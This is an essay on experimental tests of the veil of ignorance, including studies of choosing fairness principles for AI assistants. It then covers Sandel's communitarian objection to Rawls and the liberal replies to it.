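Each euro a chooser transfers lowers her expected winnings by 25 cents, so full equality, which takes a transfer of 8 euros, lowers them from 6 euros to 4. A chooser who cares only about her average winnings transfers nothing, while a maximin chooser transfers all 8 euros.

Hörisch compared three conditions. In one, students knew they had role A and another student had role B. In the veil condition, they chose before learning which role they would have, and another student took the other role. The lottery condition had the same uncertainty, but nobody took the other role and the money for that role was not paid out. Every student played the lottery and one of the other two conditions. Since the lottery and the veil carried the same risk, any difference in students' choices between them must come from the presence of the other person.

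| Condition | Knows own role | Another person affected | Average transfer, all | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known role | Yes | Yes | 1.61 | 0.76 | 2.37 |
| Veil | No | Yes | 3.48 | 2.81 | 5.00 |
| Lottery | No | No | 3.07 | 2.72 | 3.69 |

Students transferred more than twice as much behind the veil as when they knew they were A, but they transferred nearly as much in the lottery, where nobody else could benefit. Most of the increase therefore looks like insurance. Men transferred almost the same amount behind the veil as in the lottery. Women transferred significantly more behind the veil, but only 40 women made that choice, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Across all students, the difference between the veil and the lottery was significant only when Hörisch compared each student's two decisions.

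The experiment also bears on Harsanyi's charge that a maximin chooser behaves as if she were certain to end up in the worst position. Of the 131 students who chose behind the veil, 14 picked full equality there but not in the lottery. They were willing to take some risk with their own money, and chose the maximin split because they did not want someone else to have less or more than they did. Only three students picked full equality in both. So a person can choose as Rawls predicted without being extremely risk-averse. But only about 14% of students chose full equality behind the veil, and twice as many transferred nothing. The journal version, Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), also reports that only a minority followed maximin, and that many people preferred more equal splits partly as insurance and partly because they valued equality.

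In *Whose impartiality?*, Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010) compared people who had a stake in the outcome with people who had none. The participants, 192 students at a German university, worked in groups over 12 rounds. Three members of each group started each round with sums that averaged 40 units. In the most unequal round, they had 0, 20 and 100. A chooser then divided another 180 units among the three, and could always bring all three to exactly 100.

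A veiled participant could expect 100 units on average however she divided the money, because she was equally likely to be in any of the three positions. Dividing it equally therefore did not lower her expected payment. Yet veiled participants equalised the final amounts in only 57% of their decisions, compared with 68% for detached observers, who received a fixed payment and belonged to none of the three positions. In the journal version, Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2013) say that risk preferences "partly explain" the less equal divisions behind the veil. The more willing veiled participants said they were to take risks, the less equal their divisions were, since some hoped to land in the position that got most. Attitude to risk did not significantly predict the observers' decisions, and a separate test of how cooperative people were did not predict anyone's.

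Aguiar and colleagues also included involved spectators, who had no stake either but had each received a low, medium or high starting sum, like the members of the group, and knew which it was. They equalised in 54% of decisions. When they did not, they tended to favour whoever shared their position, most clearly if their own sum was low. Although the positions were arbitrary, sharing one was apparently enough to produce some loyalty, which suggests that having nothing to gain does not by itself make people impartial.

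These experiments are strong evidence that the 6.5% figure understates how much risk matters. When researchers change the situation instead of asking people for their reasons, insurance and gambling explain much of what people do behind a veil. Study 4 of the harvesting game is close to Hörisch's lottery because bots have no use for a bonus, so caution alone could explain the veil's effect. Telling participants that the other three fields were empty would be a cleaner test.

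People most likely chose from a mix of motives that varies from person to person and with the stakes. The bonuses in the harvesting game were small, so participants had little reason to protect themselves against ending up in the worst position. People choosing principles for an AI system that allocates hospital beds would have much more to fear from that position, so a majority for the principle of prioritizing the worst-off would be weaker evidence of what they thought was fair.

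### Whether people kept their choice

If participants chose a principle because they thought it fair, at least some should keep it when it no longer suits them. The question about a second round, in a newly drawn field, tested this. A person who would gain by repeating her choice may do so for the bonus, so Weidinger and colleagues concentrated on participants with a "motivation to change". These people had benefited from their chosen principle in the first round but would lose the AI's help if they kept it in their new field. Some had chosen the worst-off principle and drawn a sparse field, then a dense one. Others had chosen the maximising principle and drawn a dense field, then a sparse one.

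Among these participants in studies 1 to 3, those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to repeat their choice than those who had known their field. The odds ratio was 8.6 in study 1 (95% interval 2.3 to 34.0), 3.8 in study 2 (1.9 to 7.7) and 3.3 in study 3 (1.1 to 10.5). There was no significant difference in study 4, with the disclosed bots, or in study 5, with the unlabelled principles.

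Study 2 was large enough to analyse the two principles separately. Among people who had chosen the worst-off principle and would now lose by it, 66% of the veil group kept it, compared with 30% of the control group. Among people who had chosen the maximising principle and would now lose by it, 29% of the veil group kept it, compared with 33% of the control group. The veil made people more likely to stand by the worst-off principle but had no visible effect on whether they stood by the maximising principle.

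We would expect this if many people who chose the maximising principle behind the veil were placing a bet. The principle offered the larger average bonus, and a gambler has no reason to keep a bet she knows she has lost. Harsanyi's chooser would have kept the principle, at least if she was making a moral judgment, because the group's average is the same whichever field she gets. Most participants did not reason that way. The 66% who kept the worst-off principle are harder to explain as people seeking insurance, because they no longer needed it.

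The comparison with the control group is complicated because participants behind the veil benefited from their chosen principle only by luck, while controls often chose a principle because it benefited them. As a rough check, 262 participants in study 2 had a motivation to change, of whom 96 had chosen behind the veil and 166 were controls. The 96 are about a quarter of the veil group, as expected by chance, since half would benefit in the first round and half of those would then draw the opposite kind of field. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly 85% of the controls must have chosen the principle that favoured them.

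The comparison also leaves out the controls who had already shown that they would make a sacrifice. A participant who knew she had a dense field and still chose the worst-off principle did not count as having a motivation to change, because her principle had not benefited her in the first round. The 30% figure is therefore low partly because the group excludes some of the most principled people and includes many self-interested ones, who followed their interests in both rounds.

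The veil may therefore only have stopped people from choosing a principle out of self-interest, without making anyone more committed to the one they chose. More of the choices would then have rested on reasons that still applied after a change of field. A public body might not care which explanation is right, because it wants principles that people will keep when their circumstances change. But if the veil only removed self-interested choices, the results are weaker evidence for the researchers' suggestion that reasoning about fairness behind it gives people a lasting commitment.

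To support that suggestion, Weidinger and colleagues point out that participants behind the veil who had appealed to fairness were more likely to keep their choice even when it disadvantaged them. The odds ratios were 7.6, 4.8 and 3.3 in the first three studies. The groups were small, with 27, 96 and 78 people, and the interval in study 1 runs from 1.4 to 51.2. The analysis also pools people who chose either principle. Those who talked about fairness had mostly chosen the worst-off principle, and people behind the veil who had chosen that principle were much more likely to keep it. A comparison only among people who had chosen the worst-off principle would show whether those who called it fair were more likely to keep it.

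Study 3 has a further problem because its participants harvested trees themselves, and some did much better or worse than their field would predict. A slow player in a dense field might finish last and reasonably think of herself as disadvantaged, although the AI would not help her under the worst-off principle. The researchers therefore left 421 of the 707 participants (about 60%) out of their analysis of endorsement. Their reason was sensible, but it meant excluding people based on how they had played after making their choice.

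The second round was also hypothetical in every study. Keeping the worst-off principle cost participants nothing, so the share who kept it, 66%, is probably higher than it would have been with money at stake. The other 34% abandoned the principle even though they had no financial reason to.

### What returned when the veil lifted

Rawls's argument from the strains of commitment requires that people could honour their principles from any position, not just choose them again. He doubted that people at the bottom of a utilitarian society could do this, and the figures for the maximising principle fit that doubt. Of the people who chose it behind the veil and then moved to a sparse field, 71% gave it up. Among those who chose the worst-off principle and moved to a dense field, about half as many gave it up. But participants in the harvesting game were only asked to choose a principle again, not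 to comply with the old one. People who want a different rule may still obey the one they have, as voters on the losing side of an election usually do.

In other laboratory experiments, reported in *The social contract in the lab*, Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi tested whether people follow a rule for dividing money that they agreed on before knowing their roles, when they could gain by breaking it. They connect compliance with what Rawls called the sense of justice, a desire to uphold fair institutions that develops once people know who they are and see that others uphold them too. Participants were likely to comply if they had made the agreement with the people now in their group and expected those people to comply as well. Newcomers from another group were less likely to comply, even if their old group had adopted the same rule. A review of this work, *Conformity preferences and the Rawlsian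 sense of justice*, describes the difference as significant.

In *Distributive Justice in the Lab*, Marcon, Francés-Gómez and Faillo (2020) compared using the veil alone, as a thought experiment, with reaching an actual agreement behind it. They conclude that the agreement is what motivates people to follow fair rules. This is a problem for choosing AI principles with the method used in the harvesting game, where each participant chose alone and in secret. And if a few thousand people choose principles for a system that millions will use, most users will be like the newcomers, who had no part in the agreement and felt less bound by it.

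The best sign that people can live with such a choice comes from Frohlich and Oppenheimer's *Choosing Justice in Experimental Democracies with Production* (online 2014). Participants worked for an income under a principle of distribution and a matching tax system, so they gained or lost real money. This makes the study a harder test than a question about an imaginary round. Working under the principle did not reduce participants' overall acceptance of it, particularly if they had helped to choose it. Those who took part in the discussion, the choice and the work also became surer of their preferences.

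In all these experiments, people learned only their place in the task when the veil lifted, which was a role, an income or a field of trees. The parties in Rawls's original position would learn much more, including whether they were devout or had lost their faith, whether they had children, and what language and history their people shared. Rawls claims that they would still endorse the principles after learning all this. The harvesting game supports a small part of this claim, which is that many people will say they still favour a principle that seems fair after gaining a financial reason to reject it.

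The experiment could not test the rest, because participants still knew their faiths, families and communities when they chose. In one respect this makes their endorsement more credible than that of Rawls's parties, since they had no forgotten loyalty that could later overturn the choice. But the game did not involve those loyalties. A parent who agrees that an AI tutor should spend its time on the weakest pupils may accept that her taxes will pay for it, and still find the principle hard to stand by when the tutor leaves her own daughter to work alone.

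## How the list of options shapes the answer

Participants in the harvesting game chose between two principles, so their choices show only which of the two they preferred. Rawls acknowledged that his argument depends on the list of principles the parties compare. Anyone who uses a veil to choose principles for AI has to write such a list, and changing it can change which principle the people behind the veil choose, even if their reasoning stays the same.

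### One veil, several lists

Suppose four fields yield 2, 6, 12 and 20 trees without help, and an AI assistant can follow one of three principles. Under the worst-off principle it helps in the two sparsest fields, and under the maximising principle in the two densest. The floor principle maximises the average once everyone has a guaranteed minimum, here 6 trees, so the AI brings the sparsest field up to 6 and spends the rest of its time in the densest.

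| Principle | Harvests | Lowest | Average | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off | 8, 9, 12, 20 | 8 | 12.25 | 2.44 |
| Maximising | 2, 6, 18, 30 | 2 | 14 | 2.19 |
| Floor of 6 | 6, 6, 12, 28 | 6 | 13 | 2.35 |

Suppose four people are behind a position-only veil, each equally likely to get any of the fields. A maximin chooser compares the lowest harvests and picks the worst-off principle. Someone who wants the largest expected harvest picks the maximising principle, which averages 14. Someone who insists on at least 6 trees, and then wants the highest average, rules out the maximising principle and picks the floor principle, because its average of 13 is higher than the worst-off principle's 12.25.

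The last person is moderately averse to risk. Economists often represent such a person with a logarithmic utility function, which makes every doubling of the harvest equally valuable, so that going from 2 trees to 4 is worth as much as going from 10 to 20. Her expected utility under the worst-off principle is

¼ (ln 8 + ln 9 + ln 12 + ln 20) ≈ 2.44,

compared with 2.35 under the floor principle and 2.19 under the maximising principle. She picks the worst-off principle too, although she takes all four fields into account and would accept a lower minimum in return for large enough gains elsewhere. Much milder caution leads to the same choice. If her utility were the square root of her harvest, the worst-off principle would still come out narrowly ahead, at 3.44 against 3.41 and 3.40.

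A vote for the worst-off principle is therefore poor evidence of maximin reasoning. It isn't evidence against Harsanyi either, because the logarithmic chooser maximises her expected utility, as he recommends, but values each extra tree less the more she has. The same formula can also express a moral view instead of caution about her own harvest. Prioritarianism is usually the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, although a big enough benefit to someone better off can outweigh it. A prioritarian could choose the worst-off principle here and still reject maximin.

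Adding a graduated principle to the list would separate the two. Under this principle, the AI might give some help in every field and more in the sparser ones, producing 7, 10, 13 and 21 trees. The average is 12.75 and the average logarithm is 2.46, just above the worst-off principle's 2.44.

| How the person chooses | Worst-off or maximising only | Floor principle added | Graduated principle also added |
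|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Worst-off | Worst-off | Worst-off |
| Highest expected harvest | Maximising | Maximising | Maximising |
| At least 6 trees, then the highest average | Worst-off | Floor | Floor |
| Logarithmic utility | Worst-off | Worst-off | Graduated |

Three of the four people support the worst-off principle when there are two options, but when there are four, each person wants something different and only the maximin chooser still supports it. The worst-off principle would still not win if the people compared the principles in pairs, as Rawls's parties do. It beats the maximising principle by three votes to one but loses to the graduated principle by three votes to one, because everyone except the maximin chooser prefers the graduated principle.

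The example shows only that this can happen, since the figures could easily have been different. But the majority for the worst-off principle in the harvesting game is compatible with at least three views about what the AI should do.

### Groups that could choose a floor

Frohlich and Oppenheimer included a guaranteed minimum income among the options in their experiments on distributing income. Groups of five students chose a principle for an imaginary society with five income classes. They could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest. Before discussing the principles and choosing one unanimously, the students practised applying them in rounds that paid real money.

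In one set of 34 groups, 23 chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Only one chose to maximise the lowest income (the maximin principle). Of the four options, maximin is the closest to the worst-off principle in the harvesting game.

A shorter list could have hidden this. Suppose all 34 groups had faced only the worst-off and maximising principles in the tree example, and the 23 groups had wanted a floor of 6 trees. Those 23 would all have chosen the worst-off principle, because the maximising principle leaves someone with 2 trees. With the one maximin group, at least 24 of the 34 groups, or about 71%, would have chosen it, which would look like strong support for Rawls.

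The result also fits the weak point in Rawls's case for maximin, which is much weaker when a decent floor is among the alternatives. But "a floor" covers a range of principles. If the minimum in the tree example is 2, the floor principle gives the same result as the maximising principle, and if it is 8, the highest minimum on offer, it gives the same result as the worst-off principle. Two groups can therefore both vote for a floor and still disagree about how much the people at the bottom should be guaranteed.

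Another reason for caution is that five people who must agree unanimously are likely to compromise, and a floor is the obvious compromise between members who want to protect the poorest and members who want a higher average. The 23 groups show what students could agree on after discussion, which may not be what each would have picked alone. For AI principles that millions of people have to live with, it may be more useful to know what people can agree on.

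Later experiments had similar results. Weidinger and colleagues cite J. P. Bruner's *Decisions behind the veil* (2018) alongside Frohlich and Oppenheimer's work as support for principles that combine a floor with maximisation. They also mention studies in Korea, Poland and the United States among the evidence that results behind a veil are fairly stable across cultures. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents, which chose the same principle even more uniformly than the human groups.

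### Choices about life and death

In other experiments, reasoning behind a veil of ignorance first led participants to make more utilitarian choices in a philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a decision about a donation and a question about policy for self-driving cars. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports these results from seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 participants in total.

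The philosophical dilemma was the footbridge case, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a bridge into its path. Participants in the veil condition imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six. They then said whether, purely out of self-interest, they would want the decision-maker to push. Their chance of living would be 5 in 6 if the decision-maker pushed and 1 in 6 otherwise. Afterwards they read the ordinary version and gave their moral judgment of it. The control group read only the ordinary version, in which few people normally favour pushing.

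In this two-stage design, Huang and her co-authors recorded what people thought about an ordinary dilemma after the veil exercise was over, whereas the researchers in the harvesting game recorded what people chose behind the veil. Any effect of the veil here is therefore a change in a moral judgment that participants make knowing their own position.

American participants could send $200 to a charity in India that would cure two people of blindness or to an American charity that would cure one, as Huang explained in Marketplace's *Want to be fair try ignorance* (2020). The donation was real, and according to the careers site The Ladders, the researchers drew one participant at random and sent the money to the charity that person had chosen. In the self-driving car case, the car can swerve into a wall and kill its passenger or stay on course and kill nine pedestrians.

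| Case | Chance of a good outcome if more people benefit | Chance if fewer people benefit | Worst outcome under either option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 5 in 6 | 1 in 6 | Death |
| Self-driving car | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 | Death |
| Charity | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 | Blindness |

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, object that the car experiment made the utilitarian option the safer one and then told participants to be selfish. They describe swerving as the risk-averse choice, but a person doesn't have to dislike risk to prefer a 9 in 10 chance of living to a 1 in 10 chance. This strengthens their underlying point, since anyone who wants to live would choose to swerve. Participants may then have approved of swerving in the second stage partly to stay consistent with their first answer.

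One of the experiments, with 735 participants, tested some of the alternative explanations. Everyone did a similar exercise with the same kind of arithmetic, but the comparison group imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, report that the veil group still gave more utilitarian answers afterwards. This shows that calculating odds and imagining other positions are not enough to produce the effect. The result is weaker evidence on whether a wish to be consistent explains it, because the reversed odds made staying on course the selfish choice, so that wish would have pushed the two groups in opposite directions. However, the 2019 paper concludes from the experiments as a whole that anchoring on an earlier answer cannot explain the results.

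Martin and her colleagues also gave participants an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian. Participants then had the same odds of survival whichever way the car went, and they still favoured saving the larger number. They were also more willing to buy a car that would do so, whereas people in earlier research had approved of such cars but wanted to own one that protected its passengers. This is good evidence that people care about the number of lives and not only about their own odds. But an even chance of each role gives one passenger as much weight as all the pedestrians combined. Harsanyi's veil gives an equal chance of being each person, so anyone designing a veil also has to decide whether to make the chances equal across people or across roles.

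The number of lives at stake affects people's choices even without a veil. In the first experiment of *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021), 325 participants took the perspective of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Passengers were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and pedestrians were the most willing. But support for sacrificing the passenger grew as the number of pedestrians rose from one to ten, and with five or ten, pedestrians and observers no longer differed significantly. This suggests that people are already fairly close to agreement in a dilemma with nine pedestrians and one passenger.

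### Why the results are compatible

In the 2017 conference abstract *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman called their early findings "contrary to the Rawlsian account". They later argued in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that the findings support consequentialism, the view that an action's rightness depends on its consequences. The harvesting game appears to support the opposite conclusion, since most people behind its veil gave up a larger total to help the worst-off.

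Comparing the options removes the conflict. The worst-off person dies whether the car swerves or stays on course. Maximin compares only those two outcomes, so it gives no reason to prefer either option. Leximin, a common extension of maximin, breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst-off person under each option, then the third, and so on. The second-worst-off person lives if the car swerves and dies if it does not, so leximin favours swerving, as utilitarianism does. The same reasoning applies to the footbridge and the charity.

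In these dilemmas, no option helped the worst-off person while lowering the total, so participants could not choose between Rawls's priority and Harsanyi's. In the harvesting game they had to choose, because the AI could collect more trees for people who already had plenty. Someone who gives strong priority to the worst-off could choose both the worst-off principle for the trees and the car that saves nine people without being inconsistent.

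The footbridge case tests whether people will judge an action by its results when it involves using someone as a means of stopping a trolley. The veil exercise presents the whole choice as odds of survival, which leaves out the feature that makes many people refuse to push. This may help people think impartially, or it may lead them to overlook a reason they would still accept. Neither possibility counts for or against Rawls's difference principle, which applies to institutions rather than single emergencies.

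A better test would include an option that raises the minimum but saves fewer people. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, designed such a test with a self-driving car, one passenger and three pedestrians. The 239 Italian participants in their first study saw each person's chance of survival under three neutrally named manoeuvres. They chose first without knowing which figures belonged to the passenger and which to the pedestrians, and then again with those labels added. They did not know which person they would be in either round.

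| Manoeuvre | Survival: passenger | Survival: three pedestrians | Average survival | Chose it without role labels | Chose it with role labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1%, 1%, 99% | 50% | 4% | 6% |
| Save the most people | 1% | 99%, 99%, 99% | 74.5% | 64% | 52% |
| Maximin | 42% | 38%, 38%, 90% | 52% | 33% | 42% |

Most participants chose to save the most people, but between a third and two-fifths chose maximin, even though it lowers the average chance of survival from 74.5% to 52% when each position is equally likely. That is almost one more expected death among the four people. An experiment with only the first two manoeuvres would have found overwhelming support for saving the most people and missed the sizeable minority who wanted to share out the risk.

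Bruno and colleagues had expected maximin to be more popular without the labels, because that version hides more information, which makes it closer to Rawls's veil. They found the reverse, and suggest that people think more about sharing risk when the figures belong to a passenger and pedestrians instead of unknown characters. But everyone saw the version without labels first, so some may also have changed their answer because they were choosing a second time.

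The shift might also come from how participants understood the odds. The instructions gave them even odds of being the passenger or one of the pedestrians, and some may have taken this to mean a 50% chance of being the passenger. On that reading, once the labels appear, a participant's own chance of surviving is 50% if the car saves the most people and about 49% under maximin, so choosing maximin barely lowers her chance. Protecting the passenger would give her the best chance, about 66%, but very few people chose it. Pure self-interest therefore explains little of what participants did behind the veil.

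Self-interest explains more of what participants chose once they knew their role. Among those who learned they were the passenger, 44% chose maximin and 28% chose to save the most people. Among those who learned they were a pedestrian, 23% chose maximin and 72% chose to save the most people. Maximin raises a passenger's chance of survival from 1% to 42% without openly putting the passenger first, so people can also choose a principle that protects the worst-off because they themselves are the worst-off.

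### What the author of the list decides

Deciding who is worst-off requires first deciding what to count. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people about a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old patient arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever got the ventilator would live to 80. In two studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, people who had first imagined an even chance of being either patient were more willing to give it to the younger one. Older participants, who otherwise tended to oppose this, came to support it.

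The researchers present giving the ventilator to the younger patient as a utilitarian choice, because the younger patient gains 55 years and the older one only 15. But if the good is length of life, maximin recommends the same choice, because someone dies at 25 if the older patient gets the ventilator and nobody dies before 65 if the younger one does. If the good is years gained from treatment, whoever goes without the ventilator gains none, so maximin ranks the two options equally. If the good is the number of lives saved, utilitarianism ranks them equally too. What each principle recommends therefore depends on how the good is measured, even when the facts and options stay the same.

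Rules of equality raise the same problem. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing the instructions "provide equal benefits to everyone" and "spend equal time assisting everyone". In the harvesting game these would conflict, because a minute of help produces more trees in a dense field than in a sparse one. Similarly, an AI tutor that gave every pupil equal time would help some much more than others. Anyone who includes only one of these instructions in the list has already decided whether equality means equal time or equal benefits.

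A longer list of options lets people express more views, but it is not automatically fairer. If each person votes for only one option, two similar principles can split the support of people who would be content with either, and a principle they all dislike may come first. Asking people to rank the options or compare them in pairs would reveal this, although Arrow's theorem means that every method of combining rankings has flaws. A designer could at least repeat the procedure with options added and removed, and treat a principle as well supported only if it does well against several serious rivals.

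The wording of the options also affects people's choices, even when the outcomes stay the same. Michaelson (2015) found in *Biases in choices about fairness* that several biases familiar from gambling also affect choices about fair distributions. These include the biases behind prospect theory, according to which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point and dislike losses more than they like equal gains. A hospital could describe the same AI triage rule as giving extra attention to the sickest patients or as taking attention away from everyone else, and a veil would not stop people from reacting differently to the two descriptions.

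The version of the harvesting game with "Principle A" and "Principle B" suggests that removing the descriptions is not a neutral solution. Weidinger and colleagues quote an earlier remark by Huang's team that the veil needs "a kind of spontaneous 'microphilosophizing'" to work, and people need some description of the principles to do that. A designer could give different participants different but equally accurate descriptions and check whether the result holds.

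Members of the public could also help write the list, so that it doesn't contain only the goods that researchers find easy to measure. A congregation might ask for an option that protects its day of rest, and speakers of a minority language might want an AI system to preserve that language even if fewer people benefit. But people can only suggest such options if they know what they believe and which communities they belong to. They would then have to choose among the options under a full veil, without knowing which of those commitments were their own.

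## Sandel's objection to the unencumbered self, and the replies

Behind a full veil, a woman who belongs to a congregation chooses principles without knowing that she belongs to it. Rawls thought this ignorance made the choice fair, but the political philosopher Michael Sandel thought it misrepresented the woman. He set out his objection in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) and condensed it in a 1984 essay, "The Procedural Republic and the Unencumbered Self", which Farrelly reprints in *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004).

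### The argument

Rawls gives the right priority over the good. Sandel explains that this means nobody may sacrifice a person's rights for the general welfare, and that the principles defining those rights do not rest on any particular view of the good life. He disputes the second claim.

Sandel traces that claim to Kant. Kant thought that desires could not support a moral law that holds for everyone, because people want different things, and even when they all want happiness, they disagree about what it is. He based the law on the rational subject, who can will independently of any desire. Rawls wanted Kant's conclusion without this subject, who seems to stand outside the world of experience, and he used the original position to reach it. Partisan Review (1984), reviewing Sandel's book, describes Rawls's goal as an "Archimedean point" for appraising society that does not depend on anyone's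 existing desires. Sandel thinks that Rawls brings Kant's subject back when he describes the parties in the original position.

His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If principles of right are to be independent of every conception of the good, the person who chooses them must have an identity that does not depend on any aim or attachment.
2. Such a person can take up attachments and drop them, but no attachment can be part of who she is.
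3. Real people have attachments that are part of who they are.
4. The original position therefore misdescribes the people on whose behalf the parties choose.

Sandel calls the person in the first two premises the unencumbered self. However strongly she holds her values, she is always distinct from them. The attachments in the third premise are constitutive. They are ties to a family, people, faith or place that partly make someone who they are, and that they did not simply choose. A man who leaves his tennis club has lost a pastime, but if he left the religion he grew up in, he might say he no longer knew who he was. Sandel thinks unencumbered selves can join together to cooperate, but cannot belong to a community that is part of their identity.

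Sandel thinks constitutive attachments also create obligations. In a passage from his 1982 book quoted in Partisan Review, he writes that "to some I owe more than justice requires or even permits". He thinks a person who could not form such ties would have no character or moral depth. One of his later examples is Robert E. Lee, who opposed secession but resigned from the US Army because he would not fight against Virginia. The example shows how strong such a tie can be, but Lee went on to fight for the Confederacy, which defended slavery. That is a good reason to want principles of justice that do not defer to people's loyalties.

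Alasdair MacIntyre and Charles Taylor make related criticisms of liberalism. In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre argues that people understand their lives as stories that began before they made any choices. Everyone starts out as somebody's child and a member of some city or nation, and inherits debts and expectations with these roles. He criticises Americans who deny any responsibility for the effects of slavery because they never owned slaves, since he thinks they are treating their own history as something they can decline.

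Taylor argues that choice makes sense only if some things already matter to the chooser. The liberal philosopher Will Kymlicka partly agrees, writing in *Liberalism and Communitarianism* (1988) that telling people to act freely does not tell them which activities are worth doing. According to *Challenging Taylor's Ontology of Common Sense*, Taylor also holds that people's deep beliefs about what exists and matters influence their politics whether or not they acknowledge it. If so, keeping such beliefs out of a discussion may only hide their influence.

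The name "communitarian" came mostly from these writers' critics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. MacIntyre rejects it, Taylor has called himself a liberal, and Sandel prefers "republican", according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Communitarianism*. Sandel asks whether anyone can justify individual rights without relying on some view of the good life. He does not want to put the community's wishes above those rights.

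### Whether the veil implies a theory of the self

Sandel concludes that the original position misdescribes people. To discredit the principles, he also needs to show that principles chosen by misdescribed parties have no authority over real people. In his main reply, Rawls challenges this step.

Rawls (1985), in *Justice as Fairness*, calls the original position a "device of representation". He argues that reasoning under its restrictions no more commits us to a theory of the self than playing Monopoly commits us to believing that we are landlords in a desperate rivalry. The parties exist only in the argument. Rawls hides their social position to represent a conviction he expects his readers to share, that being rich is not a good reason to favour principles that suit the rich. He treats other facts about people, including their conceptions of the good, the same way. In *Political Liberalism*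 (1993) he built this reply into a restatement of his whole theory.

Other defenders of Rawls describe this as bracketing, which means setting something aside for a particular purpose without giving it up. An examiner who marks anonymous scripts knows that the candidates have names, but leaves the names out because they have no bearing on the quality of the answers.

The Monopoly comparison answers only part of the objection. It shows that people can reason as the parties do without believing they are like the parties. But nobody has to live by the result of a Monopoly game, whereas Rawls's principles are meant to govern people's lives. The comparison with anonymous marking is better because it includes a reason for hiding the names. Rawls needs a reason of that kind for everything the veil hides. He has an obvious one for hiding wealth, but it is much harder to find one for hiding moral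 and religious convictions, because they may be a person's best reasons for accepting or rejecting a principle.

Sandel's reading of Rawls has some basis in the text. Rawls wrote in 1971 that "the self is prior to the ends which are affirmed by it", which Sandel treats as a statement of the Kantian view. Michael Rosen, in *Liberalism, Republicanism and the Public Philosophy of American Democracy*, argues that Rawls was making a much weaker claim in context. Rawls was arguing against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the one aim that should govern all others, and meant that even a dominant aim has to be chosen from among many. Elsewhere in the 1971 book, Rawls says that people choose between their possible future desires in the light of their present ones. Someone who chooses this way is not detached from all her present desires. Rosen places Rawls's view somewhere between Kant's abstract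 self and a self consisting only of its current desires and experiences.

Rosen also disputes the premise that giving the right priority over the good requires an unencumbered self. Rosen argues that the state can stay neutral between ways of life simply because treating some conflicting values equally is fair. A devout Catholic might support neutrality for religious reasons, because she thinks faith is worthless when the state compels it. She would regard her Catholicism as part of who she is and still give the right priority in politics. Neutrality therefore does not require the Kantian self Sandel describes, though that self would be enough to support it.

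Rawls needs some assumptions about persons. As Rosen points out, his argument against utilitarianism assumes that people are separate from one another, since a loss to one person would matter less if everyone were the same person. Rawls himself says that a theory may depend on metaphysics even if its author disavows it. He allows that his own theory may have metaphysical presuppositions, but thinks they would be too general to favour one philosophical account of persons over another.

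In his 1985 reply, Rawls also concedes that his theory starts "from within a certain political tradition" and draws on ideas in the public culture of constitutional democracies, such as the idea of citizens as free and equal. The person who reasons behind the veil therefore relies on ideas from that tradition, even though she does not know her own faith or family. This is closer to Sandel's view than the 1971 book seems to be, but it also exposes Rawls to an objection usually raised against communitarians. Matravers and Pike (2003), in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy*, observe that those who root moral norms in existing communities have trouble answering the charge of relativism, while those who construct principles still have to say what they construct them from. If Rawls constructs his from democratic culture, he needs a further argument for people who reject that culture.

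### Attachments people cannot imagine giving up

Rawls accepts Sandel's premise about real people. He writes in 1985 that citizens may find it "simply unthinkable" to view themselves apart from certain convictions and loyalties, and that without them they might see no point in carrying on. He says that these ties belong to a person's nonpublic identity, while her public identity is her legal standing, which consists of her rights, her property and the claims she can make. When Saul of Tarsus became Paul the Apostle on the road to Damascus, his aims and character changed completely, but in a modern state he would still have been the same citizen in law, with the same property and debts.

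The distinction has a moral purpose. Rawls contrasts it with societies where basic rights depend on religion or class, so that a convert can lose her legal standing. Someone with a strong constitutive attachment has good reason to prefer Rawls's arrangement, at least if she might live under a government that does not share it.

The phrase "part of who I am" can mean several things. A person may mean that she would be lost without a tie, which is a psychological claim, or that the tie gives her duties she never agreed to, which is a moral claim. She may also mean, literally, that she would stop existing if the tie ended and someone else would take her place. Rawls agrees that people can be lost without their ties, and his view of citizenship allows for unchosen duties to their parents or their people. The literal claim would conflict with his view, but it is hard to believe, because we hold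 converts to the promises they made before they converted. Sandel's argument depends on the psychological and moral claims, which are probably true for many people.

Sandel's claims about attachment may be less true of some people than of others. Honneth (1995), in *The Limits of Liberalism*, says that people's growing detachment from the social forms they are born into has come to be seen as a defining feature of the age. Sandel can reply that people who feel detached still depend on ties they have stopped noticing. But if describing people as deeply attached fits only part of a population, a procedure based on that description could also misdescribe some of the people it is for.

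Kymlicka replies in *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989) that liberals only have to claim that a person can question any particular aim, not that she can stand apart from all her aims at once. A woman deciding whether to remain a Catholic may rely on her love for her children and her respect for honesty. At another time she may question how she is bringing up her children, and rely on her faith. In each case she compares two lives that are both full of commitments, so she never has to imagine a self without any.

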